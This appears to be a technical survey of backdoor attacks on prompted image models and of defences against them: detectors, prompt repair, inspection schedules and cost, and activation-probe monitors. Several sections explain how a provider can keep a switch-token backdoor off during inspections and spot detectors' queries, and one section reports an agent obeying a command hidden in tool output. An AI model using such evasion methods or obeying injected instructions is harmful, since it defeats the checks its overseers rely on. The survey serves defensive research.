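| ISSBA | 0.589 | 97.1% | 41.1% | 42% |
| SWARM | 0.500 | 96.9% | 58.5% | 60% |

The implied shares for WaNet and SWARM are almost the same, even though their ordinary ASRs were very different. The detector was at chance on both. Where it did a little better than chance, the implied share is lower. The second formula predicts this pattern. For the first to hold, the attacks would have to fail far more often on accepted images than on triggered images in general.

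This is still an inference, because Yang and colleagues do not state the denominator. Checking their released code would be the best way to settle it. Ecosyste.ms (2024), an index of open-source projects, lists the repository as last updated in July 2024.

Scale-Up blocked about 36% of triggered images, which left an ASR-D of 61.75%. If the inference is correct, it could not tell triggered images from clean ones, so it probably blocked a similar share of clean images too. Blocking images at random at that rate would have given the same ASR-D. Few customers would accept a filter that rejects a third of their ordinary images, so the ASR-D reflects the choice of threshold more than the quality of the detector or the attack.

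### Is clean-mode inspection a fair test?

Testing in clean mode makes sense because the customer cannot choose the mode. The provider holds the switch token, which for this backbone is 768 numbers, or about 3 kilobytes, and can attach it for a single customer or a single afternoon. Yang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving system that passes its regular checks in clean mode, until an attacker who wants to harm a particular car turns on the backdoor when the car starts. They add that frequent inspection is impractical for customers. A defender who tests only with the backdoor on would not learn whether the defence can detect it while it is off, which is when the attacker expects inspections to happen.

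But a customer can also run STRIP, Scale-Up and TeCo on every input, not just in occasional checks. With STRIP, the service receives the incoming image and then its blended copies. For the attack to work on an image that contains the trigger, the model must be in backdoor mode when it processes that image. It will still be in that mode for the copies unless the provider switches it off within seconds. Filtering every input therefore tends to put the inspection and the attack in the same mode, which is the combination with no published result.

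A determined provider could get around this by recognising the detector's queries. A hundred mixtures of the same picture, or eleven copies of increasing brightness, are easy to spot, so the provider could attach the switch token for the first request and remove it when the copies arrive. This requires a second system to identify the queries, which Yang and colleagues neither built nor tested. In their protocol, they assume that the model is in clean mode whenever a detector runs.

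A provider with this much control also has simpler options. Instead of adding a vector, it could switch between an honest prompt and a poisoned one, since a second set of 50 vectors takes up only about 150 kilobytes. It could also send selected requests to another model, or change the answer before returning it. Any detector would fail against these methods if the provider behaved honestly during the inspection. The detectors fail in clean mode because the provider can change the system, and a learned switch token is only one way to do that.

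Yang and colleagues partly answer this in an appendix, where they argue that recognising the right scene and changing the answer is harder for an attacker than relying on a trigger. This makes sense if the provider does not know in advance which images matter and an accomplice can mark them. The switch token could also suit a dishonest employee, because a colleague is more likely to be suspicious of a line of code that changes answers than of one more vector in a file of learned vectors.

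The trigger still has to reach the model, and in SWARM's threat model the attacker controls the prompt and the rest of the model but not the images that users submit. SWARM's trigger is a precise pattern of faint noise over the entire picture, so it cannot be stuck on a road sign like the Post-it note in the *BadNets* experiment. In the self-driving example, someone would have to add it to the camera's digital image. The provider could do this when the image arrives, but it could just as easily change the model's answer then.

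The attack is more plausible where outsiders submit image files. Suppose a website uses a hosted classifier to block forbidden pictures. An accomplice of the provider adds the noise to a forbidden picture and uploads it, and the provider attaches the switch token at the agreed time. The website's operator controls neither step. The website could still damage the noise by resizing or compressing the picture before it reaches the classifier, but the main experiments do not test this.

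### BadBone: a backdoor that depends on the user's prompt

A backdoor can also be inactive during inspection without a provider who switches it off. In *BadBone*, Yang and colleagues (a different group from the one behind SWARM) poison the backbone so that the backdoor works only when the input contains the trigger and the model has a learned prompt. The attacker has to prepare for a prompt that the victim has not trained yet. They collect images similar to the victim's and alternate between two phases. In the first, they freeze the backbone and train a prompt, as the victim later will. In the second, they freeze that prompt and train the backbone to minimise

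γ · (error on triggered images, with the attacker's label) + β · (error on clean images from the victim's task) + α · (error on the original task)

The last two terms keep the backbone useful. Two rounds took about 11.5 hours on a single graphics processor. The trigger was a white 10 × 10 pixel square. On CIFAR-10, it made the model assign 97.64% to 98.92% of images to the attacker's class, depending on the backbone. The backdoor also worked with another kind of prompt. When the victim trained a fixed patch instead of the border that the attacker had used, the ASR was 97.28%.

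To check that the trigger does nothing by itself, Yang and colleagues added it to images from the backbone's original 1,000-class task and ran the backbone without a prompt. They report that the backbone assigned 0.10% of these images to the target class, the same as a clean backbone and the rate expected by chance.

Other figures from this test are hard to reconcile with the paper's other results. The paper reports that ResNet-50 misclassified 24.16% of triggered images with both the clean and the poisoned backbone. But the poisoned ResNet-50 was 72.03% accurate on the original task without the trigger, so it misclassified about 28% of those images, and adding a white square should not make it more accurate. The clean and poisoned figures are also identical to two decimal places for the other two backbones, which suggests that the same model was measured twice or that the numbers were copied.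 The backdoor may still be inactive without a prompt, but this test is weaker evidence of that than it seems.

The important difference for defenders is that a BadBone victim can train a prompt and then inspect the complete system, whereas a SWARM customer cannot attach the switch token. Yang and colleagues tested their three detectors on the complete system, so the backdoor was available in those tests, but they ran the three removal methods on the backbone alone.

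| Defence | Applied to | Result on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Backbone with prompt | Judged all six poisoned models clean |
| ABS | Backbone with prompt | Judged all six poisoned models clean |
| MNTD | Backbone with prompt | 98% and 100% of meta-classifiers flagged the two BiT-M models, but at most 40% flagged any ResNet model |
| NAD | Backbone alone | ASR on ResNet-50 was 99.10%, against 98.66% before |
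| CLP | Backbone alone, ResNet-18 only | Stopped the attack; accuracy on the victim's task fell from 77.52% to 52.10% |
| D-BR | Backbone alone, ResNet-18 only | Did not stop the attack; accuracy fell to 13.94% |

ABS stimulates individual neurons to see whether any can force a particular class, then tries to reconstruct a trigger for the suspicious ones. CLP prunes the parts of a network that react most strongly to small changes in the input. D-BR looks for samples whose representation changes unusually under image transformations and makes the network unlearn them.

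Yang and colleagues say the defences failed because the backdoor is active only when the prompt and trigger are both present. This could explain why NAD failed, since it retrained the backbone on ordinary images without a prompt. It explains the results of Neural Cleanse and ABS less well, because the prompt was in place and both methods search for a trigger themselves. Those two methods must have failed for some other reason, which the experiments do not identify.

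MNTD's success on BiT-M also needs a control. The results do not include scores for clean models, so the meta-classifiers may have flagged the BiT-M models because of their backbone rather than the backdoor. Testing a clean BiT-M with a prompt would have distinguished between these explanations.

Yang and colleagues seem too harsh in calling CLP ineffective because of the large drop in accuracy. A prompt on a clean ResNet-18 reached only 54.10% on the same task. The poisoned backbone did better because the attacker had trained it on images from the victim's task, and CLP removed most of that advantage together with the backdoor. This left the victim with 52.10% accuracy, about two points below the clean backbone.

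## Tests of removing the backdoor or repairing the prompt

A defender can try to remove a backdoor from a suspect prompt without first proving that it contains one. This succeeds if the trigger stops working and accuracy on ordinary inputs stays about the same. Some methods partly achieve this when the defender has the whole prompt. None of the methods tested on SWARM worked, because the provider keeps the switch token.

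### Pruning and denoising a pixel border

Huang and colleagues pruned pixels from their poisoned borders. On ResNet-50, BiT-M and the Instagram network, the ASR fell substantially only after they removed more than 70% of the pixels, and by then benign accuracy was also falling sharply. The same happened with optimised triggers.

CLIP kept its accuracy even when Huang and colleagues removed every pixel of the prompt, so a CLIP user could get rid of the backdoor by discarding the prompt. They attribute this to CLIP's ability to classify images from the names of the classes, which the other backbones lack. With those backbones, the prompting method matches the new classes to the old ones by number, so an output that once stood for some unrelated category now stands for "automobile". Because the matching is arbitrary, the outputs are meaningless without a prompt.

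Even on CLIP, the cost of discarding the prompt depends on the task. Bahng and colleagues measured CLIP's accuracy with and without a clean border:

| Dataset | With the prompt | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| EuroSAT (satellite pictures) | 96.4% | 40.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 88.4% | 5.1% |
| Pets | 85.0% | 85.9% |

On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, CLIP without a prompt did worse than random guessing among ten digits. Huang and colleagues do not say which dataset they used for pruning, but the accuracies in their denoising test match those for CIFAR-10, where CLIP needs the prompt relatively little. Their result probably would not hold on EuroSAT or SVHN.

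Denoising cleans the image instead of changing the prompt. Huang and colleagues used DAPAS, a network that learns to restore disturbed images. After they trained it on random noise, the ASR on ResNet-50 fell from 99.96% to 0.00%, but accuracy fell from 54.24% to 16.57%. On CLIP, the ASR fell from 99.99% to 4.84% and accuracy from 92.66% to 40.65%. Accuracy fell by between 38 and 52 points across the four backbones.

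The near-zero ASRs are also misleading. The triggered test images evidently include real automobiles, the attacker's class, because CLIP with a clean prompt puts 9.93% of the triggered images in that class while classifying about 93% of ordinary images correctly. An ASR of 0.00% therefore means that ResNet-50 no longer recognised even the real automobiles. The denoiser had damaged the images so badly that the ASR gives little information about the trigger.

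After denoising, the attack using the optimised trigger on CLIP still worked on 53.42% of images. It worked on 24.38% even when Huang and colleagues trained the denoiser on the attacker's exact trigger.

### Training a new prompt away from the old one

Khan and colleagues developed DePLe (Defense via Prompt Learning), a repair method for medical image models. Like CLIP, these models turn an image and a description of each class into vectors and choose the class whose vector is most similar to the image's. The prompt's learned vectors come before every class name, so they shift all the class vectors.

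DePLe is meant to undo an attack in which the attacker trains the prompt together with a trigger. The trigger combines a fixed 24 × 24 pixel patch in a corner with faint noise of at most 8 brightness steps. Training positions the class vectors so that images with the trigger are most similar to the class the attacker chose.

DePLe starts a new prompt from scratch and keeps the suspect one as a fixed reference point, or anchor. Let *a*ᵢ be the text vector of class *i* with the suspect prompt, and *b*ᵢ the vector of the same class with the new prompt. For *c* classes, the defender trains the new prompt to minimise

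classification error on clean images − (1/*c*) Σᵢ ‖*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ‖²

The first term trains the new prompt on the task. The second is the average squared distance between the old and new class vectors, and subtracting it pushes the new vectors away from the old ones. All the vectors have length 1, so the squared distance cannot exceed 4. Without such a limit, the optimiser could keep lowering the total by moving the vectors apart without reducing the classification error.

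Khan and colleagues used 32 labelled images per class and a single graphics card with 24 GB of memory. They tested four models on six datasets, two on chest X-rays and two on microscope images of tissue. Each class served in turn as the attacker's target, and the table gives averages over these runs. The ASR excludes images that already belong to the target class.

| Model | Dataset | ASR before | ASR after | Benign accuracy before | Benign accuracy after |
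|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP | COVID | 99.6% | 5.1% | 81.3% | 83.3% |
| MedCLIP | RSNA18 | 99.5% | 33.4% | 61.0% | 68.0% |
| MedCLIP | MIMIC | 99.1% | 19.2% | 47.2% | 50.5% |
| BioMedCLIP | COVID | 100.0% | 54.4% | 84.1% | 83.4% |
| BioMedCLIP | RSNA18 | 99.9% | 30.8% | 63.6% | 57.7% |
| BioMedCLIP | MIMIC | 99.6% | 42.5% | 36.8% | 35.9% |
| PLIP | Kather | 98.2% | 21.2% | 87.8% | 94.3% |
| PLIP | PanNuke | 96.4% | 46.6% | 83.4% | 83.7% |
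| PLIP | DigestPath | 96.8% | 36.9% | 90.2% | 90.7% |
| QuiltNet | Kather | 95.5% | 66.6% | 89.3% | 96.2% |
| QuiltNet | PanNuke | 90.5% | 51.6% | 81.0% | 86.9% |
| QuiltNet | DigestPath | 82.0% | 66.4% | 90.3% | 90.5% |

On average, the ASR fell from 96.4% to 39.6%, while benign accuracy rose by about two points. The best result was on MedCLIP with the COVID images, where the attack almost stopped working. The smallest improvement was on QuiltNet with DigestPath, where the attack still worked two times in three. A hospital could not rely on a repair whose results vary this much, especially as it would not have the attacker's trigger to measure how often the attack still worked.

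Some of the remaining attack successes are probably ordinary mistakes. BioMedCLIP gets only about a third of the MIMIC images right, so it will put some in the attacker's class by accident. Such mistakes cannot explain the result for QuiltNet on Kather. With the repaired prompt, QuiltNet classified 96.2% of images without the trigger correctly but still put 66.6% of triggered images in the attacker's class.

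The trigger itself may be responsible. The attacker trained its noise against the frozen model, so it may push images towards the target class even with a clean prompt. In *ShadowFPT*, the trigger that Zhai and colleagues optimised against CLIP did this about half the time on one dataset. Training an ordinary new prompt without the anchor and measuring its ASR would show whether the same happened here.

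Khan and colleagues trained prompts without the anchor and found that DePLe lost the advantage in benign accuracy that it had over a clean prompt in several settings. They do not report whether the ASR also changed. DePLe discards the old prompt's values and starts afresh, which alone might account for the whole reduction in ASR.

A related method gives some support for pushing away from a suspect model. In *Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) suppressed a backdoor in CLIP's weights by training a clean prompt to classify correctly while making the image features as different as possible from those of the backdoored model. With 16 images per class, this reduced the ASR of the strongest attack they tried from 99.83% to 2.76%.

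When a language model used the backdoored CLIP to describe triggered pictures, 95.12% of its captions mentioned the attacker's class. Ordinary prompt training lowered this to 81.21%, and adding the extra term lowered it to zero. Zhang and colleagues explain that clean images do not contain the trigger, so training on them does not teach the model to ignore it. But in their setting, the backdoor stays in the frozen weights whichever prompt the defender trains. Discarding a backdoored prompt removes the backdoor too, so the extra term may be unnecessary against prompt backdoors.

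Khan and colleagues compared DePLe with four ways of altering the image before classification. Averaged over the same twelve pairs of model and dataset, the results were:

| Treatment | ASR | Benign accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4% | 74.7% |
| Blur | 72.0% | 73.6% |
| Heavy JPEG compression | 66.2% | 69.4% |
| Feature squeezing, which smooths small details | 81.0% | 73.7% |
| Pixel deflection, which replaces some pixels with neighbouring ones | 64.1% | 47.1% |
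| DePLe | 39.6% | 76.8% |

DePLe was best in nine of the twelve pairs. On QuiltNet with DigestPath, JPEG compression gave a lower ASR (60.2%) and a higher accuracy (92.0%). These treatments also work without the prompt file. The customer of a hosted service could compress every picture before uploading it, and the protection would apply whatever mode the provider had chosen. Compression might damage SWARM's trigger more, since it has fainter noise and no patch, but nobody appears to have published that test.

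Khan and colleagues leave adaptive attacks and image-side prompts to future work. An attacker who expected DePLe could train the trigger against many different prompts, so that it would still work whatever the new prompt turned out to be. DePLe measures distance between the text vectors of the classes, which a classifier without a text side doesn't have, so a user who prompts such a classifier with a pixel border would need another measure.

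The experiments tested repairs only on poisoned prompts. A defender who repairs every suspect prompt will often be repairing a clean one, and DePLe will then train the new prompt away from a good solution. The classification term should limit the harm, but the experiments do not show how much accuracy the defender would lose.

### Moving the prompt to another model

A user might hope to escape the backdoor by keeping the prompt and changing the backbone. Khan and colleagues tested this by training a prompt and trigger on one medical model and using both, unchanged, on another. They measured what the attack lost in the move:

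loss = ASR of an attack trained on the new model − ASR of the transferred attack

A value near zero means that the backdoor still works almost as well. They calculated the loss of benign accuracy in the same way.

When attacks trained on MedCLIP were transferred to BioMedCLIP, their attack success rate (ASR) fell by less than 10 points. Attacks trained on BioMedCLIP itself reached nearly 100%, so the transferred ones must still have worked around 90% of the time or more. Attacks transferred from BioMedCLIP to MedCLIP became much weaker. Transfer between PLIP and QuiltNet was similar in both directions but varied by dataset, with the worst results on Kather and the best on DigestPath.

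The strong transfer on DigestPath came with a substantial loss of benign accuracy, which a user would probably notice. The attack may also look more effective than it is, because a badly fitting prompt can send many images to one class even without a trigger. The experiment moved the prompt and trigger together, so it does not show how much each contributed. Still, the results from MedCLIP to BioMedCLIP show that changing the backbone is not a dependable repair.

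### Repairing a prompt when the provider keeps the switch token

In the removal tests on SWARM, Yang and colleagues let the user retrain the ordinary prompt vectors on 1,000 additional clean images, with the backbone frozen. They tried NAD and I-BAU, the two retraining methods described earlier, and fine-tuning, which here means ten more passes of ordinary training at a low learning rate. The user made these repairs in clean mode, and the provider then added the switch token and attacked. The table gives average ASRs over four datasets for SWARM and, for comparison, the older, always-active attacks.

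| Attack | Before removal | After NAD | After I-BAU | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 83.9% | 41.2% | 57.2% | 78.7% |
| Blended | 83.9% | 41.5% | 59.1% | 78.8% |
| WaNet | 58.9% | 14.4% | 13.0% | 45.3% |
| ISSBA | 97.1% | 11.6% | 13.4% | 25.4% |
| SWARM | 96.9% | 97.9% | 99.2% | 96.3% |

None of the methods noticeably weakened SWARM, and its ASR was slightly higher after two of them. They fail because the user never had the switch token *S*. The user's training changes the 50 ordinary vectors from *P* to a new set *P*′. When the provider attacks, the backbone runs with *P*′ and the unchanged *S*.

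The methods also had no active backdoor to remove. SWARM's training had already taught *P* to classify triggered images correctly, so NAD retrained a prompt that already behaved properly, and I-BAU searched for a weakness that appears only when *S* is present. As with the detection tests, these results do not show how well the methods would work against an active SWARM backdoor. Testing that would have less practical value than it would for detection, though, because a user who had the switch token could delete it.

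The experiment does show that the switch token *S* still works after the ordinary prompt *P* changes. It might not have, because SWARM trains *S* to work with one particular *P*. But the changes may have been small, because Yang and colleagues chose a low learning rate for fine-tuning to preserve what the prompt had learned. They also did not test *S* with a completely new prompt. If *S* did fail with one, the provider could train another switch token, since it still has the customer's images.

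Fine-tuning on clean images barely weakened some of the older attacks. On CIFAR-100, the ASR of BadNets was 86.07% before fine-tuning and 86.06% after. Because a poisoned prompt can stay poisoned through further training, users who hold the whole prompt and suspect it should retrain it from new random values, as DePLe does.

It is unclear why NAD raised benign accuracy on DMLab so much for the older attacks. The WaNet prompt rose from 33.87% to 52.24% and the ISSBA prompt from 34.18% to 53.54%, while a prompt that was never attacked reached only 36.92%. The additional images could account for some of this, but SWARM's user had the same images and ended at 33.24%. NAD seems to have changed the older prompts much more than SWARM's, so some of the difference in the table may be due to how strongly each prompt was retrained. The main point still holds, because no amount of retraining would have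 changed a token that the provider held.

DePLe would face the same obstacle. Its anchor is supposed to represent a harmful prompt, but in clean mode the only available anchor is *P*, which handles triggered images correctly. DePLe would therefore move the new prompt away from a harmless one, and the provider could then add a switch token to the new prompt.

Giving DePLe the missing token might not help much either. SWARM's backbone has no text vectors for the classes, so DePLe would have to compare image features instead. On clean images, the distillation term in SWARM's training makes those features nearly the same with and without *S*, so an anchor with the token would look much like one without it. The defender would need images with the trigger to see the difference.

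### Discarding the prompt, training one's own and hosting the model

Discarding the prompt takes no work and removes whatever was in it, but the accuracy that the prompt provided is lost too. A CLIP user sorting pets loses no accuracy, while a user reading house numbers is left without a working system. The other image backbones always need some replacement for the prompt.

Users with labelled images can train a replacement prompt themselves. Huang and colleagues took about 3 to 11 hours to train one prompt on their cluster, depending on the dataset. In *BadBone*, Yang and colleagues report 29 seconds for each pass through 25,000 images with the small ResNet-18 backbone on a single A100 graphics processor. At that rate, the 100 passes that Huang and colleagues used would take about 49 minutes. Users who could run DePLe already have what they need for this, since DePLe also trains a new prompt.

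A new prompt may not be the best replacement for a suspect one. Bahng and colleagues also trained a single linear layer on the frozen backbone's outputs. On CLIP, this layer averaged 83.1% accuracy over 12 datasets, compared with 78.2% for the pixel border, and on the other backbones it led by about 40 points. The border was better on a few tasks, including SVHN, where it led by 23 points. For most of the tasks tested, though, a user with the weights and some labelled images had little reason to use a border from a stranger.

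Training one's own prompt protects against a poisoned prompt but not a poisoned backbone. The *BadBone* attack targets victims who train their own prompts. On ResNet-50, Yang and colleagues achieved ASRs between 96.92% and 99.19% on three datasets after the victim had trained a new prompt. The attacker did not need images from the victim's dataset. With similar photographs instead, the ASR on CIFAR-10 was still 97.64%. When the attacker prepared the backbone with pictures of faces, the ASR was 79.26%, but benign accuracy was only 11.50%, so the model would have been useless to the victim.

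The user therefore needs a backbone from a trustworthy publisher. Comparing the downloaded weights with the published copy would expose tampering after publication, but would not help if the publisher was the attacker.

A customer who trains a prompt and then uploads it to a hosted service is still exposed to SWARM, because the provider can add a switch token to any prompt. To prevent this, the customer has to host the model as well. The image models in these experiments need only modest hardware. SWARM's main backbone has about 85 million parameters, which take up roughly 340 megabytes at four bytes each, and Yang and colleagues ran their experiments on graphics cards with 12 GB of memory. For a small organisation, the larger expense is likely to be staff time to keep the service running, which is often why it hired a provider.

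A self-hosted model stays in clean mode if the provider supplies SWARM's ordinary prompt without the switch token. But the provider could instead supply a prompt whose backdoor is always active, so self-hosting protects users most when they also train the prompt.

Users cannot host closed commercial language models themselves, because the developers do not release the weights. They can still avoid a custom assistant written by a stranger by giving the same model their own instructions. They then lose the benefit of the stranger's work on the prompt, and they still depend on the company that runs the model.

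## How often inspection would have to run

A provider who rarely turns the backdoor on may never face an inspection while it is on. Yang and colleagues use this point to defend the switch token. They argue that backdoor defences take computing resources, so customers cannot run them often and an inspection will hardly ever coincide with backdoor mode. They do not measure this, and they do not give an attack length, an inspection schedule or a price. The strength of the argument depends mostly on whether the provider can tell when an inspection is under way.

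### The chance of inspecting at the right moment

Suppose backdoor mode is on for a fraction *f* of the time, and the customer inspects at *n* random moments that have nothing to do with the provider's choices. Each inspection falls in clean mode with probability 1 − *f*, so the probability that at least one coincides with backdoor mode is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If the backdoor is on 1% of the time, the customer needs 299 inspections for a 95% chance that at least one happens while it is on. If it is on 0.1% of the time, the customer needs 2,995 inspections.

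Coinciding is not enough. The detector also has to notice the backdoor, which it does with some hit rate *d*, and many detectors work only if a test input contains the trigger. If the probability of that is *q*, the chance of catching the provider becomes

1 − (1 − *f* · *d* · *q*)ⁿ

The last column of the table assumes a hit rate of 80% and a 50% chance that the test inputs contain the trigger.

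| Share of time in backdoor mode | Inspections for a 95% chance of coinciding | Inspections for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 74 |
| 1% | 299 | 748 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 7,488 |
| Ten minutes in 30 days (0.023%) | 12,941 | 32,353 |

A 50% chance of including the trigger is a very optimistic assumption. SWARM's trigger is one precise pattern of faint noise, and a customer's own photographs will not contain it by accident. For STRIP, Scale-Up and TeCo, which test one image at a time, *q* is therefore practically zero, and running more inspections does not help. Methods that search the whole model for a trigger do not have this problem, and neither does MNTD, which compares the model's answers to a few learned queries with those of models known to be clean or backdoored.

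The formula also assumes that each inspection has an independent chance of catching the trigger, but a detector that misses a trigger once will often miss it every time. *RPP* (2026) reports that, with classes of equal size, STRIP caught 98.5% of inputs from BadNets, 13.3% from WaNet and none from Narcissus, three of the ten attacks it covers. A customer facing Narcissus could run STRIP indefinitely without an alarm. If there is a 50% chance that the chosen detector cannot detect the provider's trigger at all, even unlimited inspections will find the backdoor only half the time.

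### A ten-minute attack in a month

Suppose the provider attaches the switch token once in 30 days, for ten minutes. A customer who inspects every ten minutes, or 4,320 times in the 30 days, is certain to inspect during that period. The same number of inspections at random moments would leave gaps and have only a 63% chance of falling within it. Raising that chance to 95% would take the 12,941 random inspections given in the table.

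Yang and colleagues tested Scale-Up on 6,000 images per dataset, with 11 brightness levels for each. Repeating their test at every inspection would take

6,000 × 11 × 4,320 = 285,120,000

model runs, or 110 a second, day and night. If the service charged $1 for every 1,000 classifications, to pick a round figure, the month's inspections would cost about $285,000.

The computing costs far less. In the *BadBone* experiments, one A100 graphics processor trained a prompt for a small ResNet-18 at about 860 images a second. At that speed, 285 million runs take 92 hours and cost $184 at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. SWARM's vision transformer is larger and slower, but inspection skips the gradient calculations that training needs, so the actual cost could be several times higher or somewhat lower. Either way, the obstacle for the customer is the provider's price per request. Renting a processor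 wouldn't avoid it, because only the provider's system has the switch token.

These figures are for repeating a published experiment, which differs from what a real customer would do. Half of the 6,000 images contained the trigger. A customer who had the trigger could send one image containing it every ten minutes and check whether the answer was wrong. This would take 4,320 runs a month and no detector. Without the trigger, the customer would have only the clean images, which contain nothing for Scale-Up to find in either mode.

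Searching for an unknown trigger takes longer, and the search may outlast the attack. *DeBackdoor* (2025) describes a search by simulated annealing, a form of guided trial and error that needs no gradients. On a V100 processor, searching for a patch trigger in a vision transformer for traffic signs took about 60 seconds per class. The dataset has 43 classes, so one inspection lasts about 43 minutes. Even if the customer searched continuously, the chance that the whole search for the attacker's class fell within the ten minutes of backdoor mode would be only about one in five. Neural Cleanse has the same difficulty and also needs the model's weights. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) reports Neural Cleanse processing times of 2.3 seconds for handwritten digits, 75 seconds for traffic signs and 250 seconds for a set of celebrity faces.

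MNTD would be much cheaper to repeat. Each inspection takes ten queries, so 4,320 inspections would take 43,200 model runs and cost about $43 at $1 per 1,000 runs. The customer would first have to train the example prompts, and nobody appears to have tested MNTD on SWARM with the switch token attached. If it worked, the provider could no longer rely on the cost of repeated inspection to avoid detection.

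The fastest detectors would miss this kind of attack because they check a model's weights, and the backbone's weights are clean in both modes. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) presents a scanner that checks the weights of an image classifier in about a millisecond, and in under five milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card. All 4,320 scans would take about five seconds of computing on the faster machine, but every scan would correctly report that the weights are clean.

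Frequent inspection also produces false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per inspection, 4,320 inspections of a clean model would produce about 43 on average. If a customer got a genuine alarm and repeated the test ten minutes later, the model would be back in clean mode, so the alarm would look like another false one.

### Checking every live input

The customer can instead run a detector on each image as it arrives. The attack succeeds only if an image with the trigger goes through the service in backdoor mode, and a per-image check examines that same image. The customer therefore doesn't have to supply the trigger or happen to test at the right time. If the system also stays in backdoor mode for the detector's altered copies of the image, catching the attack depends only on the detector's hit rate.

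Inspection requires extra computation for every image, including the harmless ones. *BeniFul* (2024) reports 100 model runs per image for STRIP, 10 for Scale-Up and 80 for TeCo, but these numbers depend on the settings.

Gao and colleagues found that STRIP needed only ten blended copies, not 100, on one set of traffic signs. Making the copies took 0.1 milliseconds and classifying them took 6.025 milliseconds, compared with 4.63 milliseconds for an ordinary prediction. Classifying ten copies took little longer than classifying one image because the processor handled the copies together. Gao and colleagues suggest increasing the number of copies until the spread of entropies on clean images settles. A customer can do this without any triggered images.

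Scale-Up needs five brightened copies by default. In *SCALE-UP* (2023), the paper that introduced it, detection and prediction together took about 5% longer than prediction alone. TeCo needs many more runs. According to *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (2023), it applies 15 kinds of damage at up to five strengths, for a maximum of 75 extra runs. It stops increasing the strength of each kind once the label changes, so fragile images need fewer runs. It also worked fairly well with fewer strengths. With a single strength, it would need only 15 runs.

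These delays are a poor measure of total computation. *IBD-PSC* (2024) points out that its speed comparison assumes enough memory to process everything at once. Its detector runs each image through five copies of the model, each with some internal parameters amplified, so memory multiplied by time is five times that of ordinary use. A defender can load all five copies and wait no longer than usual, or load one at a time and wait five times as long. A customer of a hosted service doesn't have this choice, and the service may accept the copies only as separate requests and charge for each.

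Even so, checking every image can take fewer model runs than frequent inspections. Suppose the customer sends 10,000 images a day, or 300,000 in 30 days. Scale-Up with five copies per image adds 1.5 million runs, TeCo at most 22.5 million, and STRIP with 100 copies 30 million. The ten-minute inspection schedule takes 285 million. Scale-Up would reach that total only at 57 million images a month.

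A customer could run even fewer inspections by checking a random sample of live images, but detection would again depend partly on luck. If the customer checks one image in ten and each check has an 80% chance of catching a triggered image, an attacker who submits a single triggered image has an 8% chance of being caught. With 50 such images, the chance rises to 98%. Sampling therefore suits a website that expects a steady stream of forbidden pictures better than a car that could crash because of one wrong answer.

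### False alarms on live inputs

At 10,000 images a day, a filter that wrongly flags 1% of clean images produces 100 false alarms daily. In the month with the ten-minute attack, that makes 3,000 false alarms and perhaps one genuine alarm. This may be acceptable if flagged images only go to a slower check, but probably not if a person has to look at each one.

Scale-Up can be much worse. In IBD-PSC's comparison across eight attacks on CIFAR-10, Scale-Up wrongly flagged 19% to 29% of clean images from ordinary classes and 54% to 94% of clean images that really belonged to the attacker's class. This makes sense because a backdoored model readily assigns images to that class and still does so when they are brightened. The customer can reduce the problem by setting a separate baseline for each class, which requires some labelled images.

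Moving the threshold cannot always bring the false alarm rate down to a chosen target. With five copies, Scale-Up's score can take only six values, from no labels kept to all five. If more than 1% of clean images keep all five labels, flagging only the top score still produces too many false alarms, and the only stricter setting is to flag nothing. *IDEA* (2026) encountered this problem when it tested detectors on agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. With a target of 1% false alarms, Scale-Up never raised an alarm, on clean or triggered steps. STRIP caught 93.7% of the steps with a patch trigger but at most 16.9% of those with any other type of trigger.

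Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the number of clean examples needed to set a threshold. (This is not the Gao behind STRIP.) To be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is at most α, the defender needs at least

log 0.05 / log(1 − α)

independent clean examples. For 5%, that is 59. For 1% it is 299, and for 0.1% it is 2,995, the same numbers as for coinciding with a rare backdoor. The reason is the same too: seeing a 1-in-100 event at least once, with 95% confidence, takes 299 attempts. The formula applies only if the clean examples resemble the inputs that arrive later.

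False alarms also add up when one task involves many checks. Gao calculates that if each check has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a task with ten checks has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, and a task with 20 has a 64% chance. An agent that consults a hosted model at every step could therefore stop partway through most harmless tasks.

### Cheaper monitors for the host

Whoever runs a language model can avoid the extra model runs by using an activation probe. This is a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a request. The model computes these anyway, so the probe gets them without extra computation, as *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) points out. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that such probes outperformed language models at the same task for less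 than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending 8% of cases on to a language model lowered the error rate further, although the error bars were wide. In Gao's measurements, reading the activations added 0.067% to the running time when the model handled eight requests together.

*Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes a free library for running probes on live traffic in two common systems for running language models. An inline probe pauses the model until it finishes its check, and can then stop the answer. An asynchronous probe runs alongside the model and adds no delay, but it can only report what it finds. If it falls behind, the default setting discards the oldest data in its queue, so a busy service may not check everything.

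Stopping an answer also takes time. In vLLM, a program that serves many users at once, the model produces at least one more token after an inline probe raises the alarm. A token is a word or part of a word, so a classifier that answers "positive" or "negative" may finish its answer before it can be stopped. The host can still withhold the answer if it does not send each token to the user immediately.

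These monitors suit an honest platform that hosts custom assistants written by strangers. They do not help against a dishonest provider, who could switch the monitor off or ignore it. Customers cannot run one themselves, because a service that returns only answers gives them no access to the model's internal numbers.

It is also unclear how well probes would find prompt backdoors. Khatri cites research in which a probe detected a backdoor in a model's weights. One of Gao's experiments is closer to a prompt backdoor, because the harmful instruction was in the text the model read. An agent received a command hidden in a tool's output, and the probe had to predict whether the agent would carry it out. The probe had a high AUROC (0.922), but with the threshold set for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the command. Two related monitors, set for 10%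 false alarms, produced nearly twice that rate. A platform therefore has to test a probe at the threshold it will use and on traffic like its own.

| Check | Extra model runs per input | Reported delay | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|---|
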